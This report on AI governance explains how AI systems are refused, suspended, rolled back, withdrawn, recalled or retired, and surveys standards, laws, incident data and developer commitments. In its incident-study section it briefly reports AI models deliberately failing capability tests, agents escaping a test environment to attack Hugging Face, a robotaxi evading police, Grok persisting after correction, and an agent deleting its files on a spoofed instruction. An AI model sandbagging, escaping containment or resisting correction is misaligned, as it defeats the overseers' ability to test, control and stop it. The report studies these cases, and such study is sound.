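# Refusal, rollback and retirement in the governance of AI systems

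## The stages of an AI system's life and the ways it can be stopped

People who build or use an artificial intelligence (AI) system sometimes have to stop it. A company may decide not to release a product it has finished. A hospital may switch off a tool for an afternoon, go back to last month's version, or give the tool up for good. Laws, technical standards and company policies on AI increasingly deal with six main acts of this kind: refusal, suspension, rollback, withdrawal, recall and retirement. Refusal here means deciding not to build, buy or release a system, not a chatbot declining a request. Official documents use several of these terms loosely, so readers can easily mistake a rule about one act for a rule about another.

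### Models, systems and the people responsible for them

A hospital's emergency department might use a triage tool, software that sorts arriving patients by how urgently they need care. The tool's model, the trained component that produces outputs, takes in a patient's age, pulse, temperature, blood pressure and the nurse's notes, and returns a score from 1 (see at once) to 5 (can wait). The AI system is the model together with everything through which the hospital uses it: the screen that shows the queue, the link to the patient records, the alarm that sounds at a score of 1, and the nurse who can overrule the score.

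Formal definitions are a little narrower. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy states, adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* in 2019. Its current wording defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates such outputs for objectives that people define, while a model is only a representation of some thing, process or data. Neither definition includes the nurse, but it makes sense to do so when discussing how to stop a system, because the nurse has to deal with the queue once the tool is off.

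One model can be part of many systems. The model in the triage tool might also rank calls for an ambulance service. If the hospital drops its tool, the ambulance service can keep using the model, but if the model's maker shuts it down, both lose it. The hospital can also replace the model and keep the tool. *Decommission*, the Australian government's guidance for its agencies, distinguishes decommissioning, which covers the entire production system, from retiring a model or dataset while the system is still in use.

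The provider is the company that develops the tool and sells it under its own name. The deployer is the hospital that uses the tool in its work. A hospital that trains its own tool is both. If a triage company builds its tool on another firm's language model, that firm is also a provider, further up the supply chain. Terms vary here too, since the ISO/IEC vocabulary lists "AI producer", "AI provider" and "AI customer" as separate roles.

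The two parties have different information and different powers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) points out in *AI RMF 1.0*, its framework for managing AI risk, that developers often lack information about how others may use their system. Deployers may not recognise that their use carries risks the developer did not foresee. The hospital can disconnect its own copy in minutes, but it probably cannot repair the model and has no control over the copy in the next town. The provider can repair the model and control the other copies once it knows that something is wrong.

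### Where the standards put retirement

A life cycle describes the stages a system passes through. The main standards agree on most of these stages but differ on how the life cycle ends.

The OECD's 2019 text divided an AI system's life into four phases: design, data and models; verification and validation; deployment; and operation and monitoring. It mentioned retirement only as a decision that somebody might take. In May 2024 the OECD's Council adopted a longer list, which runs from planning and design through data collection, model building, testing, deployment and operation to a final phase, "retire/decommission". In a report written ahead of that revision, the OECD (2024) called the simplified scheme "substantively the same but clearer". That seems to understate the change to retirement, because a phase, unlike a decision, implies work that somebody has to plan and staff. Under the current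 text, the decision to retire a system can come at any point during operation and monitoring, so retirement is not reserved for old systems. The revision also added a principle that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways.

The ISO/IEC vocabulary defines a life cycle as the evolution of a human-made thing "from conception through retirement". Its stages are inception, design and development, verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, continuous validation, re-evaluation, and retirement. Re-evaluation provides a formal point of choice just before retirement. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a training text on a European Commission code site, follows the same order and describes a loop from this late stage back to inception, where a team redesigns the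 system if necessary. In a separate standard on the data life cycle, ISO/IEC (2023) list data decommissioning and system decommissioning as two consecutive stages.

NIST's framework adapts a life-cycle diagram from the OECD, and an appendix describes the people and tasks involved in design, development, deployment, and operation and monitoring, but has no group of tasks for retirement. Retirement is covered instead in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), a list of outcomes that an organisation should reach, under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. Under GOVERN 1.7, an organisation has procedures for decommissioning and phasing out AI systems safely. Under MANAGE 2.4, it has mechanisms, and people who know they are responsible, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose results do not fit its intended use. NIST thus treats the ability to end a system as something an organisation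 keeps ready the whole time. One advantage is that the hospital should have its procedure before it has a tool to retire. NIST is currently revising the framework, so the numbering may change.

The plainest scheme comes from the Australian government, whose *AI system lifecycle* has just three stages: discover, operate and retire.

Any scheme of this kind can mislead readers by putting the stop at the end, because most stops come earlier. Refusals happen before deployment, and suspensions, rollbacks and recalls happen during operation. NIST allows for early stops. It says that once an organisation has mapped a system's context and risks, it should know enough for a first "go/no-go decision" on whether to design, develop or deploy the system. Under a later outcome, MANAGE 1.1, the organisation determines again whether development or deployment should proceed.

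### Six ways to stop a system

All six acts can be applied to the triage tool. The hospital has been running version 1 for a year when the provider offers version 2. The hospital's board sees in the test results that version 2 scores women with chest pain as less urgent than they are, and declines to buy it. This is a refusal, a decision made before release or purchase not to build, buy or release a system. The provider could also have refused by not releasing version 2 after seeing the same results.

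Version 3 passes its tests and goes into service. Three weeks later, nurses notice that elderly patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, keep getting a score of 4. At two in the morning, the duty manager turns the scoring off, and the nurses re-sort everyone in the waiting room by hand. Turning off the scoring is a suspension, a temporary halt of a system or one of its functions while it is in use. A proper suspension also brings the system to a safe state, a condition in which the halted system causes no further harm and leaves no dangerous task half done. Here that requires the re-sorting, because turning off the scoring alone would leave thirty people waiting in the wrong order.

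By noon the hospital's engineers have restored version 1 from a copy they kept for this purpose. Replacing the current version with a saved earlier one is called a rollback. Patients get scores again while version 3 stays out of use, but any faults in version 1 return too. The Commission-hosted training text connects rollback with version control, the practice of recording every change to code and models, because a team has to be able to trace what changed before it can sensibly revert. It also gives taking the system offline as an alternative to rollback. A model that keeps training while in use, which the ISO/IEC vocabulary calls continuous learning, has no earlier version to go back to unless someone saved one.

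Meanwhile, the provider reproduces the sepsis fault and stops selling version 3. This is a withdrawal, which prevents further supply but does not affect the forty other hospitals already running version 3. To stop its use there, the provider needs a recall, in which it either instructs the hospitals to disable version 3 or disables it itself through a remote update. European Union law defines both terms precisely.

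Two years later the hospital moves to a different product and retires the tool. Retirement, which the standards more often call "decommissioning", is the permanent and orderly end of a system's use. Simply switching the tool off would not be orderly, since other software may still depend on its scores and somebody may later need its records. Retirement is also different from deletion. The *Govern* chapter of NIST's playbook, a set of suggested actions published alongside its framework, warns that deleting models indiscriminately can increase an organisation's risk, for instance when a later legal or security investigation needs them. An organisation may store retired models in the same inventory as active ones for a set time.

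Three questions tell the acts apart. Has the provider released the system? Is the stop temporary? Who else holds a copy?

| Act | In the example | Released? | Temporary? | Who else holds a copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Board declines version 2 | No, or not to this buyer | Until someone decides otherwise | Nobody outside, if the provider refuses; perhaps other buyers, if the hospital does |
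| Suspension | Manager halts version 3 | Yes | Yes | Other hospitals, whose copies keep running |
| Rollback | Engineers restore version 1 | Yes, both versions | Often, until a repaired version arrives | Other hospitals, which stay on version 3 |
| Withdrawal | Provider stops selling version 3 | Yes | Either | Existing customers, who keep theirs |
| Recall | Provider has version 3 disabled everywhere | Yes | Either | Existing customers, whose copies are the target |
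| Retirement | Hospital ends its use of the tool | Yes | No | Perhaps other hospitals, which may carry on |

People who turn off a system, like the duty manager who turns off version 3, often cannot say whether it will ever return. Guidance on MANAGE 2.4, reproduced in *MANAGE-2.4* on the compliance site myctrl.tools, addresses this by recommending that organisations set criteria for putting updated components back into service, and that they decommission and preserve components that cannot meet them. Without such criteria, a suspension can become a retirement that nobody decided on or carried out in an orderly way. The same guidance uses the phrase "temporary and/or permanent decommissioning", which covers both suspension and retirement, though this report treats them separately. A reader who finds "decommission" in a policy therefore has to check which one its drafters meant.

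Whether and how a provider can recall copies of a model depends on where the model runs. If the triage tool runs on the provider's own servers and the hospitals connect to it, the provider holds the only copy and can both withdraw and recall the tool by switching off one service. If each hospital runs the tool on its own machines, a recall requires either a remote off-switch or the cooperation of all forty hospitals. If the provider has published the model for anyone to download, it can stop offering the file, but it has no list of who downloaded it and cannot get the copies back.

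### Binding duties, voluntary commitments and recommendations

The source of the instruction determines whether the hospital had to suspend version 3 or was merely wise to do so. A binding duty comes from a statute, a contract, or the order of a court or regulator, and someone other than the hospital can enforce it. A voluntary commitment is a promise an organisation makes about its own conduct, such as a published policy of halting any tool that misses a safety threshold. The organisation can usually rewrite that promise unless a law or contract makes it binding. A recommendation is advice from one body to others, who are free to ignore it.

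Most of the texts that define the life cycle are recommendations. OECD Decisions legally bind all members except those that abstained, but OECD Recommendations are not legally binding. A Recommendation expresses a political commitment and carries an expectation that governments will do their best. According to the OECD report, the Recommendation on AI had 46 adherents in December 2023, including all 38 OECD members and eight other states.

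NIST's framework and playbook are voluntary, even where their language is strong. When a system presents unacceptable risk, for example because severe harm is already occurring, NIST writes that its development and use "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation has the risks under control. This is about as clear an instruction to stop as the standards contain. But the framework does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate, so outside the extreme cases a hospital using it sets its own threshold, and NIST does not check compliance.

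Non-binding guidance can become law. The OECD report records that the EU adopted the OECD's updated definition of an AI system in its AI Act, a binding regulation. A contract can have the same effect on a smaller scale. If the hospital's purchase agreement obliges the provider to keep the previous version available for twelve months, the provider must give the hospital the means to roll back, even if no statute mentions it.

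## Why stopping is made a duty, and how often harmful systems are stopped

A hospital can switch off a tool that misjudges its patients without a law requiring it to. The argument for a legal duty is roughly that whoever runs a system often has reasons to keep it running, while the people it harms can seldom stop it themselves. Some failures also appear only when a system is in use, and stopping it safely takes preparation. On this view, lawmakers should oblige providers and deployers to be ready to stop a system before anything goes wrong. Perez (2026) sets out much of this argument in *The Law of Stop* and also tries to count how often anyone stops a harmful AI system.

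### The argument for a duty

Governments' experience supports the claim that failures surface late. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) found 61 automated decision systems that public bodies in Australia, New Zealand, North America and Europe had paused or cancelled. Of these, 31 were already in use. The public bodies dropped nine after a pilot and three during development, and the other 18 cases were pre-emptive bans or moratoria.

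Testing catches some bad systems, so better testing would help. The German state of Baden-Württemberg decided against using a predictive policing tool after asking outside reviewers to examine it during a trial. But testers can only try the situations they think of, and Perez cites experiments in which newer models deliberately failed tests of their abilities. A test can also need stopping. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents got out of a test environment and onto the open internet, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion before anyone knew where it came from.

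Operators plausibly have reasons to keep a harmful system running. A deployer that bought a system to save money loses the savings when it stops using it, and its managers have to admit a mistake. Redden and colleagues describe two systems that ran for years despite official reviews, press coverage and legal challenges: Australia's "robodebt", which used automated data matching to claim back welfare payments, and a Michigan system that accused people of unemployment fraud. In both cases the people accused had to prove their innocence, which gave the agencies little reason to look for errors.

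Lawsuits and bad publicity can push owners to stop harmful systems, but this pressure works unevenly. Microsoft had no special duty to stop its chatbot Tay in 2016, yet took it offline within a day, after it began producing racist output. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) studied 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms and found that when a system ended, its owner had usually chosen to end it. Consumer products were ended faster than systems that organisations used on people who might not know about them.

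Liability can also leave the maker of a system paying nothing. When a court found Arkansas's use of an algorithm for allocating home care unlawful, the state paid $460,000 to three plaintiffs. The vendor paid nothing, and hundreds of other people with similar cuts to their care got no compensation. Payment also comes late, and harm can outlast the system. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) gives the example of the Dutch tax authority, which wrongly accused about 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud and had compensated fewer than half of the recognised victims by 2021.

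Perez starts with an escalator to explain why people can't just work out how to stop a system when the time comes. In February 2026, a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone used the stop button within about two minutes. Two accidents prove little, but they suggest that a button is not enough if nobody expects to use it.

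Most AI systems are harder to stop than a simple machine such as an escalator. Shutting down a chemical plant abruptly can cause the release that the shutdown was meant to prevent, so operators follow a fixed sequence. Halting an AI agent partway through its work may likewise leave orders placed and tasks scheduled. Public agencies have faced a simpler version of this problem. Johnson and colleagues report that after courts ruled against algorithms that assessed people for benefits, officials had to scramble for a new process, such as training human assessors.

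Being ready to stop a system costs money, though, and a small firm may struggle to pay for trained staff and a fallback it may never need. Lawmakers can exempt small firms. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 but not enacted, would cover only developers above certain thresholds of computing power and revenue. But a firm's size is only a rough guide to what readiness costs or how much it matters. Johnson and colleagues found that stand-alone products such as chatbots were much easier to abandon than algorithms on which other processes depended. A small firm with a simple chatbot may need little more than a way to take it offline, but one whose software sorts emergency patients needs a proper plan, and a revenue threshold would exempt it from having one.

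People affected by a system often cannot stop it because they do not know it exists. Pittsburgh experimented with predictive policing for over a year before a report made this public. Those who do know may have to go to court. In Idaho, an algorithm cut people's home care, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours and over $40,000 on expert advice before they reached a settlement.

Giving more people the power to stop a system, or penalising those who fail to stop one, could lead to too many stops. This is probably the most serious objection, since a needless stop can also hurt people. In one case that Perez describes, an AI agent shut itself down and deleted its files because a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's. In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew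 both models from everyone, though it argued that nobody had shown any harm.

Perez would answer that a public order to stop should give reasons, expire after a short time unless renewed, and be open to prompt review. Most of the argument above also supports a duty to be able to stop a system, which is different from a duty to stop it. Being able to stop a system does not force anyone to halt one that works.

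### What stopped harmful systems

The AI Incident Database, maintained by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, is a public catalogue of reported cases in which an AI system harmed or nearly harmed people, property or the environment. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026, and Perez used 80 of them to develop a classification scheme. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then classified the other 1,400 under that scheme. Each used the database's summary and up to eight reports per incident, without access to the other's answers.

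The models first judged whether AI was central to the harm. They then recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Removing 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental left 1,213. In 972 of these, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 break down like this:

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 | 32% |
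| An order from an agency or government | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| An automatic cut-off inside the system | 32 | 13% |

Most stops came from an institution that had both the power and the will to act. The kill switch that people often imagine is the rarest kind of stop. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes, and a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022. Of the 41 court-ordered stops, 28 rested on public law, such as constitutional or human rights law, and 13 on private claims.

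The 80% figure depends partly on a strict definition. An apology, a later patch or a lawsuit does not count as a stop, and neither does withdrawing a system once the harm is complete. In 2016, a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child, and the mall docked its robots within days, but this does not count as a stop. Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, counts as a private stop. The reason for treating the two cases differently is unclear.

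The figure also describes only the database. People report harms, and they report public ones such as deepfakes more readily than less visible ones. A manager who switches a tool off before it hurts anyone will rarely make the news, so the database probably underrepresents successful stops. For the same reason, it cannot show how often people stop harmless systems, so it cannot settle the worry about excessive stopping.

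Before their disagreements were resolved, the two models' classifications matched in 91% of incidents on whether AI was central, 80% on what stopped the system, and 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 respectively, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa tends to be low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here, but 0.32 is still weak.

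Perez settled the models' disagreements partly by hand and partly by rules fixed in advance. Where no other rule applied, Perez assumed that a stop had occurred. Counting those cases as having no stop raises the share of incidents without one to about 86%. Among the 677 incidents that both models classified identically, the share is 82.6%. The finding that most incidents in the database involve no stop therefore looks solid. But the models sometimes agreed on a wrong classification. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which they had agreed, chosen mostly because they were difficult or serious, and five needed correcting.

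### Missing authority and missing technology

A stop was possible, at least in principle, in all 1,213 incidents, but 972 of them had none. In 340 of those, a stop was available and nobody used it. In the other 632, something needed for a stop was missing. In 506 of these, the technical means existed, but no one had the legal or institutional authority to use them or to make the operator do so. In the remaining 126, someone would first have had to build the technology.

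The main example of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica documented racial skew in its scores. That year the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS in sentencing, with some cautions, and the US Supreme Court later declined to hear the case. Switching COMPAS off would have been technically easy, since a judge can ignore the score. According to Perez, the courts used it routinely but had set up no body to review, suspend or withdraw it.

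COMPAS also shows how hard the category is to apply. The Wisconsin court could presumably have barred the scores but chose not to, so the case looks more like an available stop that nobody used. The two models disagreed about this boundary in 273 of the 972 incidents. Perez counted such cases as unused stops by default, so the figure of 632 may well be too low.

The division between the 506 legal cases and the 126 technical ones is less secure. The classification scheme had a rule that harm from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, counted as a legal gap, on the ground that the main thing missing was a duty to take the material down. Yet the scheme also recorded a technical limit, which is that platforms cannot reliably screen such content before it appears. Both models cited the rule in 249 of the 506 cases. Moving all of those to the technical side, which is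 an extreme reading, would cut the legal share from 80% to about 41%. Perez's own check reverses only the 78 cases that the rule decided after a disagreement, and it lowers the share no further than 68%. Still, the claim that authority is usually what is missing depends heavily on how one classifies harms like deepfakes.

The pattern reverses for physical harm and for agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps and act on the world with little supervision.

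| Among the 632 incidents | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Non-agentic systems | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic systems | 5 | 30 | 14% |

In a fatal crash in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, drove under a white trailer that its cameras did not distinguish from the bright sky. A regulator's order could not have helped at that moment, because the car had no means of detecting the hazard and stopping in time.

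Some of the physical harm came from chatbots and similar systems, which were involved in 18 of the 51 incidents with missing technology, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice. Another 15 incidents involved vehicles and nine involved robots. The numbers for agentic systems are small, and Perez did not plan this breakdown in advance, so it is best read as a strong hint. It suggests that lawmakers need more than one kind of duty. For a biased scoring system, they mainly need to give somebody the power to halt it, but for a robot or an agent they may first have to require the provider to build a way to halt it.

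Agentic systems were stopped in 32% of incidents, compared with 23% for systems that assist a human decision and 18% for non-agentic systems. The difference persists when comparing incidents with similar kinds of harm. However, the models' classifications of autonomy were among their least reliable, and people may simply be quicker to stop a system that acts by itself.

Perez counts 120 agentic incidents, and in 82 of them the system was not stopped. The authority or technology to stop it was missing in 35 of those 82, which leaves 47 in which somebody could have stopped the system and did not. With these systems, as with the escalator, people more often failed to use a stop than lacked one.

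Many AI safety researchers worry about systems that resist being stopped, but Perez counts only two cases in the database. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers after its operators first tried to correct it. Neither is a clear example of a system trying to avoid shutdown. The data end in May 2026, so they don't include the OpenAI agents' later attack on Hugging Face.

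### What made owners give up a system

The incident study shows who stopped a system, but the two earlier studies show more about why. Redden and colleagues gathered their 61 cases in 2020 through expert contacts and searches of news reports and official documents, then examined 12 in depth and interviewed 23 people. They recorded every factor that seemed to have contributed to each cancellation, so the counts overlap. A government's own doubts about whether the system worked came up in 31 cases, criticism or protest by civil society in 26, critical media investigations in 24, and legal action in 19.

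Among the 31 systems already in use, 17 cancellations involved critical media coverage and 18 followed a government review or a legal challenge. Journalists were often the first to reveal that a system existed. Nine of the 19 cases counted as "legal action" were city council bans on facial recognition or predictive policing rather than lawsuits.

Johnson and colleagues drew their 40 cases from research articles, three incident databases, expert advice and web searches. At the time of writing, owners had abandoned 24 of the systems and were still using 16. The researchers made a timeline of each case and used these to identify six phases. First, someone discovers the system or its harm. Critics then gather evidence, they spread the word, and the owner responds. Next, the owner or a public authority decides whether to repair or abandon the system. Finally, the organisation winds it down and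 either deals with past harm or fails to. The phases can repeat or overlap, and some cases skip one.

The third of these steps, publicity, was often decisive. Oregon's human services department had piloted a tool for predicting child maltreatment for four years. It decided to drop the tool two weeks after the Associated Press published a story about such tools. Every case that ended through a court or an enforcement agency took much longer, often several years. New laws banning a specific use took much less time than lawsuits under older laws. This is some of the best evidence for setting a duty in advance, although it comes from a handful of cases.

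Owners can also repair a system instead of giving it up. Epic, a health software company, had supplied a sepsis prediction model to several hundred US hospitals. After outside researchers found flaws in it, Epic rebuilt the model with different inputs and advised hospitals to train it on their own data. A repair like this can be better for patients than a permanent stop, but it doesn't resolve objections to a system's purpose, such as those to the surveillance tools in the study.

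Neither study shows how often harmful systems are stopped. Redden and colleagues looked only for systems that somebody had paused or cancelled, and Johnson and colleagues picked cases with plenty of public documentation. The count of 24 abandoned systems may also overstate how many went out of use, because a product counts as abandoned if even one customer dropped it. For instance, Palo Alto ended its contract with the predictive policing company PredPol, while dozens of other US cities kept theirs.

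### How many rules require a stop

Few rules written for AI so far contain a binding duty to stop. Perez examined 40 laws, international texts, technical standards and company policies that mainly govern AI. Perez counted a text as binding if it empowers a public authority to order a halt, obliges a private party to carry one out, or requires the system to be built so that it can be halted. Only seven qualified: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. The other 33 either do not deal with stopping or, like the NIST framework and the OECD principles, do so without legal force.

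In one sense, stopping is increasingly required. The oldest of the seven provisions, in a Korean act on digital services, dates from 2020, and the other six texts have all appeared since 2023. But the seven vary widely in what they stop. Only the EU, Vietnamese and older Korean laws provide for halting an AI system in operation. The rest act on a service or its use. California's, for example, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence if the customer has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content, but everyone else can keep using the system.

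The ratio of seven to 40 slightly understates how often the law requires stopping. Thirteen of the 40 are similar laws on companion chatbots from twelve US states, none of which requires the operator to end a conversation. Counting these as one makes the ratio seven to 28. Another nine of the 40 are technical standards and company commitments, most of which were not meant to be binding.

Perez also leaves out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as driving, and some of these laws give regulators the power to order a stop. California's motor vehicle department suspended Pony.ai's driverless testing permit in 2021, and regulators grounded the 737 MAX under aviation law. The gap in stopping powers is wider for general-purpose models, which have no such older regulator. When the US government acted against Anthropic's models in June 2026, it had to use export controls because no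 American law on AI gave it the power to halt a running system.

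## Refusal: deciding not to build, buy or release a system

A system is easiest to stop before its release, when no hospital or agency depends on it yet. The law requires some refusals, either by banning a kind of system outright or by forbidding its use until the deployer meets certain conditions. Other refusals rest only on a developer's promise not to build or release a model whose risks it cannot control.

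### Bans in the EU's AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, makes it unlawful to sell, put into service or use AI systems for certain purposes. The text adopted in 2024 lists eight:

- manipulating people through subliminal or deceptive techniques, in ways likely to cause significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or social and economic situation, again with significant harm
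- scoring people on their behaviour or personality, if this leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment
- predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits
- building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- inferring race, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and similar traits from biometric data
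- identifying people remotely and in real time in public places for law enforcement, with narrow exceptions.

The EU AI Act bans systems based on what they do and where they are used, and mostly not on how well they work. An employer who is offered software that detects anger in workers' voices must decline it even if the software is always right. Providers and deployers have to judge for themselves whether a system is banned, because no authority approves systems in advance, except that a court or an independent authority must normally authorise real-time identification by the police. Anyone who breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

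The bans still permit many uses. The ban on crime prediction covers only tools based "solely" on profiling, so a police force can still use one that also draws on other information. The Act exempts military and national security uses. It also exempts research and development before a system goes on the market, so a company can lawfully build a system that it could not lawfully sell.

### The argument against some accurate systems

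Before the Act, researchers had argued that some systems should not exist, however accurate they are. At a 2020 conference on fairness in computing, Solon Barocas and colleagues ran a session called *When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy*, on a question that researchers who work on improving algorithms tend to skip. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Barocas and Arvind Narayanan developed the argument against software that uses machine learning to predict something about a person's future and bases a decision about that person on the prediction. One of their examples is COMPAS, which scores defendants.

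They describe seven recurring flaws. Some are failures of accuracy, which a better model might reduce. A model trained in one place may not fit another, and its errors may fall more heavily on some groups. Other flaws would remain even if the predictions were perfect. A model that correctly predicts every arrest still does not predict crime, because the police do not arrest everyone who offends.

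A correct prediction also does not show which decision would help. If a defendant is likely to miss a court date because she has no transport, a bus ticket may work better than jail. Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015) described a model that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. This was true, but only because hospitals treated those patients urgently. A hospital that used the prediction to send them home would have withheld the care that lowered their risk.

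One objection to refusing predictive software is that people must still make the decisions, and they predict badly too. Judges deciding bail, for example, must make predictions with or without software. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) simulated bail decisions with data from New York City and estimated that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 25% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 42% without increasing crime.

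Wang and colleagues can reply that the simulation takes the decision as given, while an agency often has options that need no prediction, such as helping everyone who qualifies or choosing cases for inspection at random. They also mainly want to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use such a system, which is a milder conclusion than their title suggests. The objection seems strongest for bail, where the law often calls for judges to predict, and weaker for welfare checks, where a random sample is a real alternative.

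### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to meet that burden of proof for Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved a closer look. Caseworkers did this by hand, and the city hoped that the model would help it investigate fewer people wrongly and treat groups more equally. Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun reported on the project in MIT Technology Review in 2025, after a joint investigation with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

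The designers chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. It used 15 characteristics of an applicant, such as assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out gender and nationality. The city also consulted outside experts and a council that represents welfare recipients. The council opposed the project.

Although the first model did not use nationality, it wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones when the team tested it on past cases. The team then changed the weight of different cases in the training data, which largely evened out the errors. In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on about 1,600 real applications over three months. It now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating.

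Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for welfare, ended the project in November 2023, after the city had spent roughly half a million euros on it. The pilot shows that a correction that works on old records can fail on new applicants. It does not prove that a fair model is impossible, and with so few applications, some of the measured bias may have been chance. Ending the project left the choice with caseworkers, who can also be biased.

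### Conditions for US federal agencies

No law forced Amsterdam to set conditions or to act on the results. US federal agencies have had a rule requiring this since March 2024. The White House budget office (OMB) replaced the first version in April 2025 with a memorandum known as M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI*, which kept many of the earlier requirements. The memorandum covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A use can be high-impact even if a human oversees the decision.

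Each agency applies this test to itself. OMB presumes that certain categories of use are high-impact. An official who disagrees must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can overrule the official at any time. Elements of the intelligence community are exempt.

A high-impact use must meet minimum practices, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, trained staff, a fail-safe and a way to appeal. The memorandum, as quoted in the law firm Wiley's *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, required agencies to "safely discontinue" any use for which they could not meet these practices by April 3, 2026. This amounts to a duty to refuse new systems that fall short and to stop those already running.

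An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice if it would create "an unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. Agencies have to track their waivers, report them to OMB and publish them, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. Some agencies set a stricter standard. The National Archives, for example, allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances" and with a written determination, according to the National Law Review.

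For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by the deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported on all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to a pre-deployment stage. The Department of Labor had "paused or discontinued" any uses that fell short, but did not say how many. NASA said its only high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review.

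Other agencies reclassified systems as not high-impact instead of changing them, which removed the duty to comply with the requirements for high-impact systems. The Environmental Protection Agency did this for a records management tool, and the Department of Energy did it for two uses at a national laboratory, one of which was Microsoft's Copilot assistant. These reclassifications may well be correct, since a writing assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision.

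Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update and did not answer FedScoop. Homeland Security was using Mobile Fortify, an app officers use to identify people from photographs of their faces. FedScoop did not report any penalty for missing the deadline. So the rule made agencies stop some uses, but it had the least effect on agencies that kept quiet.

### Promises by developers

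In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and to publish a framework for keeping risks below them. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risks below those thresholds. This promise makes no exception for what competitors do, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them, and no authority can enforce the promise.

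The companies' own frameworks are more detailed and more conditional:

| Framework | What the company promises to hold back | Who decides | Role of competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | "Highly capable" models, until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | The promise applies only if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or if all relevant competitors have strong safeguards |
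| OpenAI, April 2025 | Further development of models with "Critical" capabilities, until it has specified adequate safeguards | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable model without them, but must say so publicly and stay more protective than the competitor |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Release of models that reach a critical capability level, until the company has approved a case for their safety | Internal governance bodies | Some safeguards are recommendations for the whole industry, on the ground that they achieve little if one company adopts them alone |

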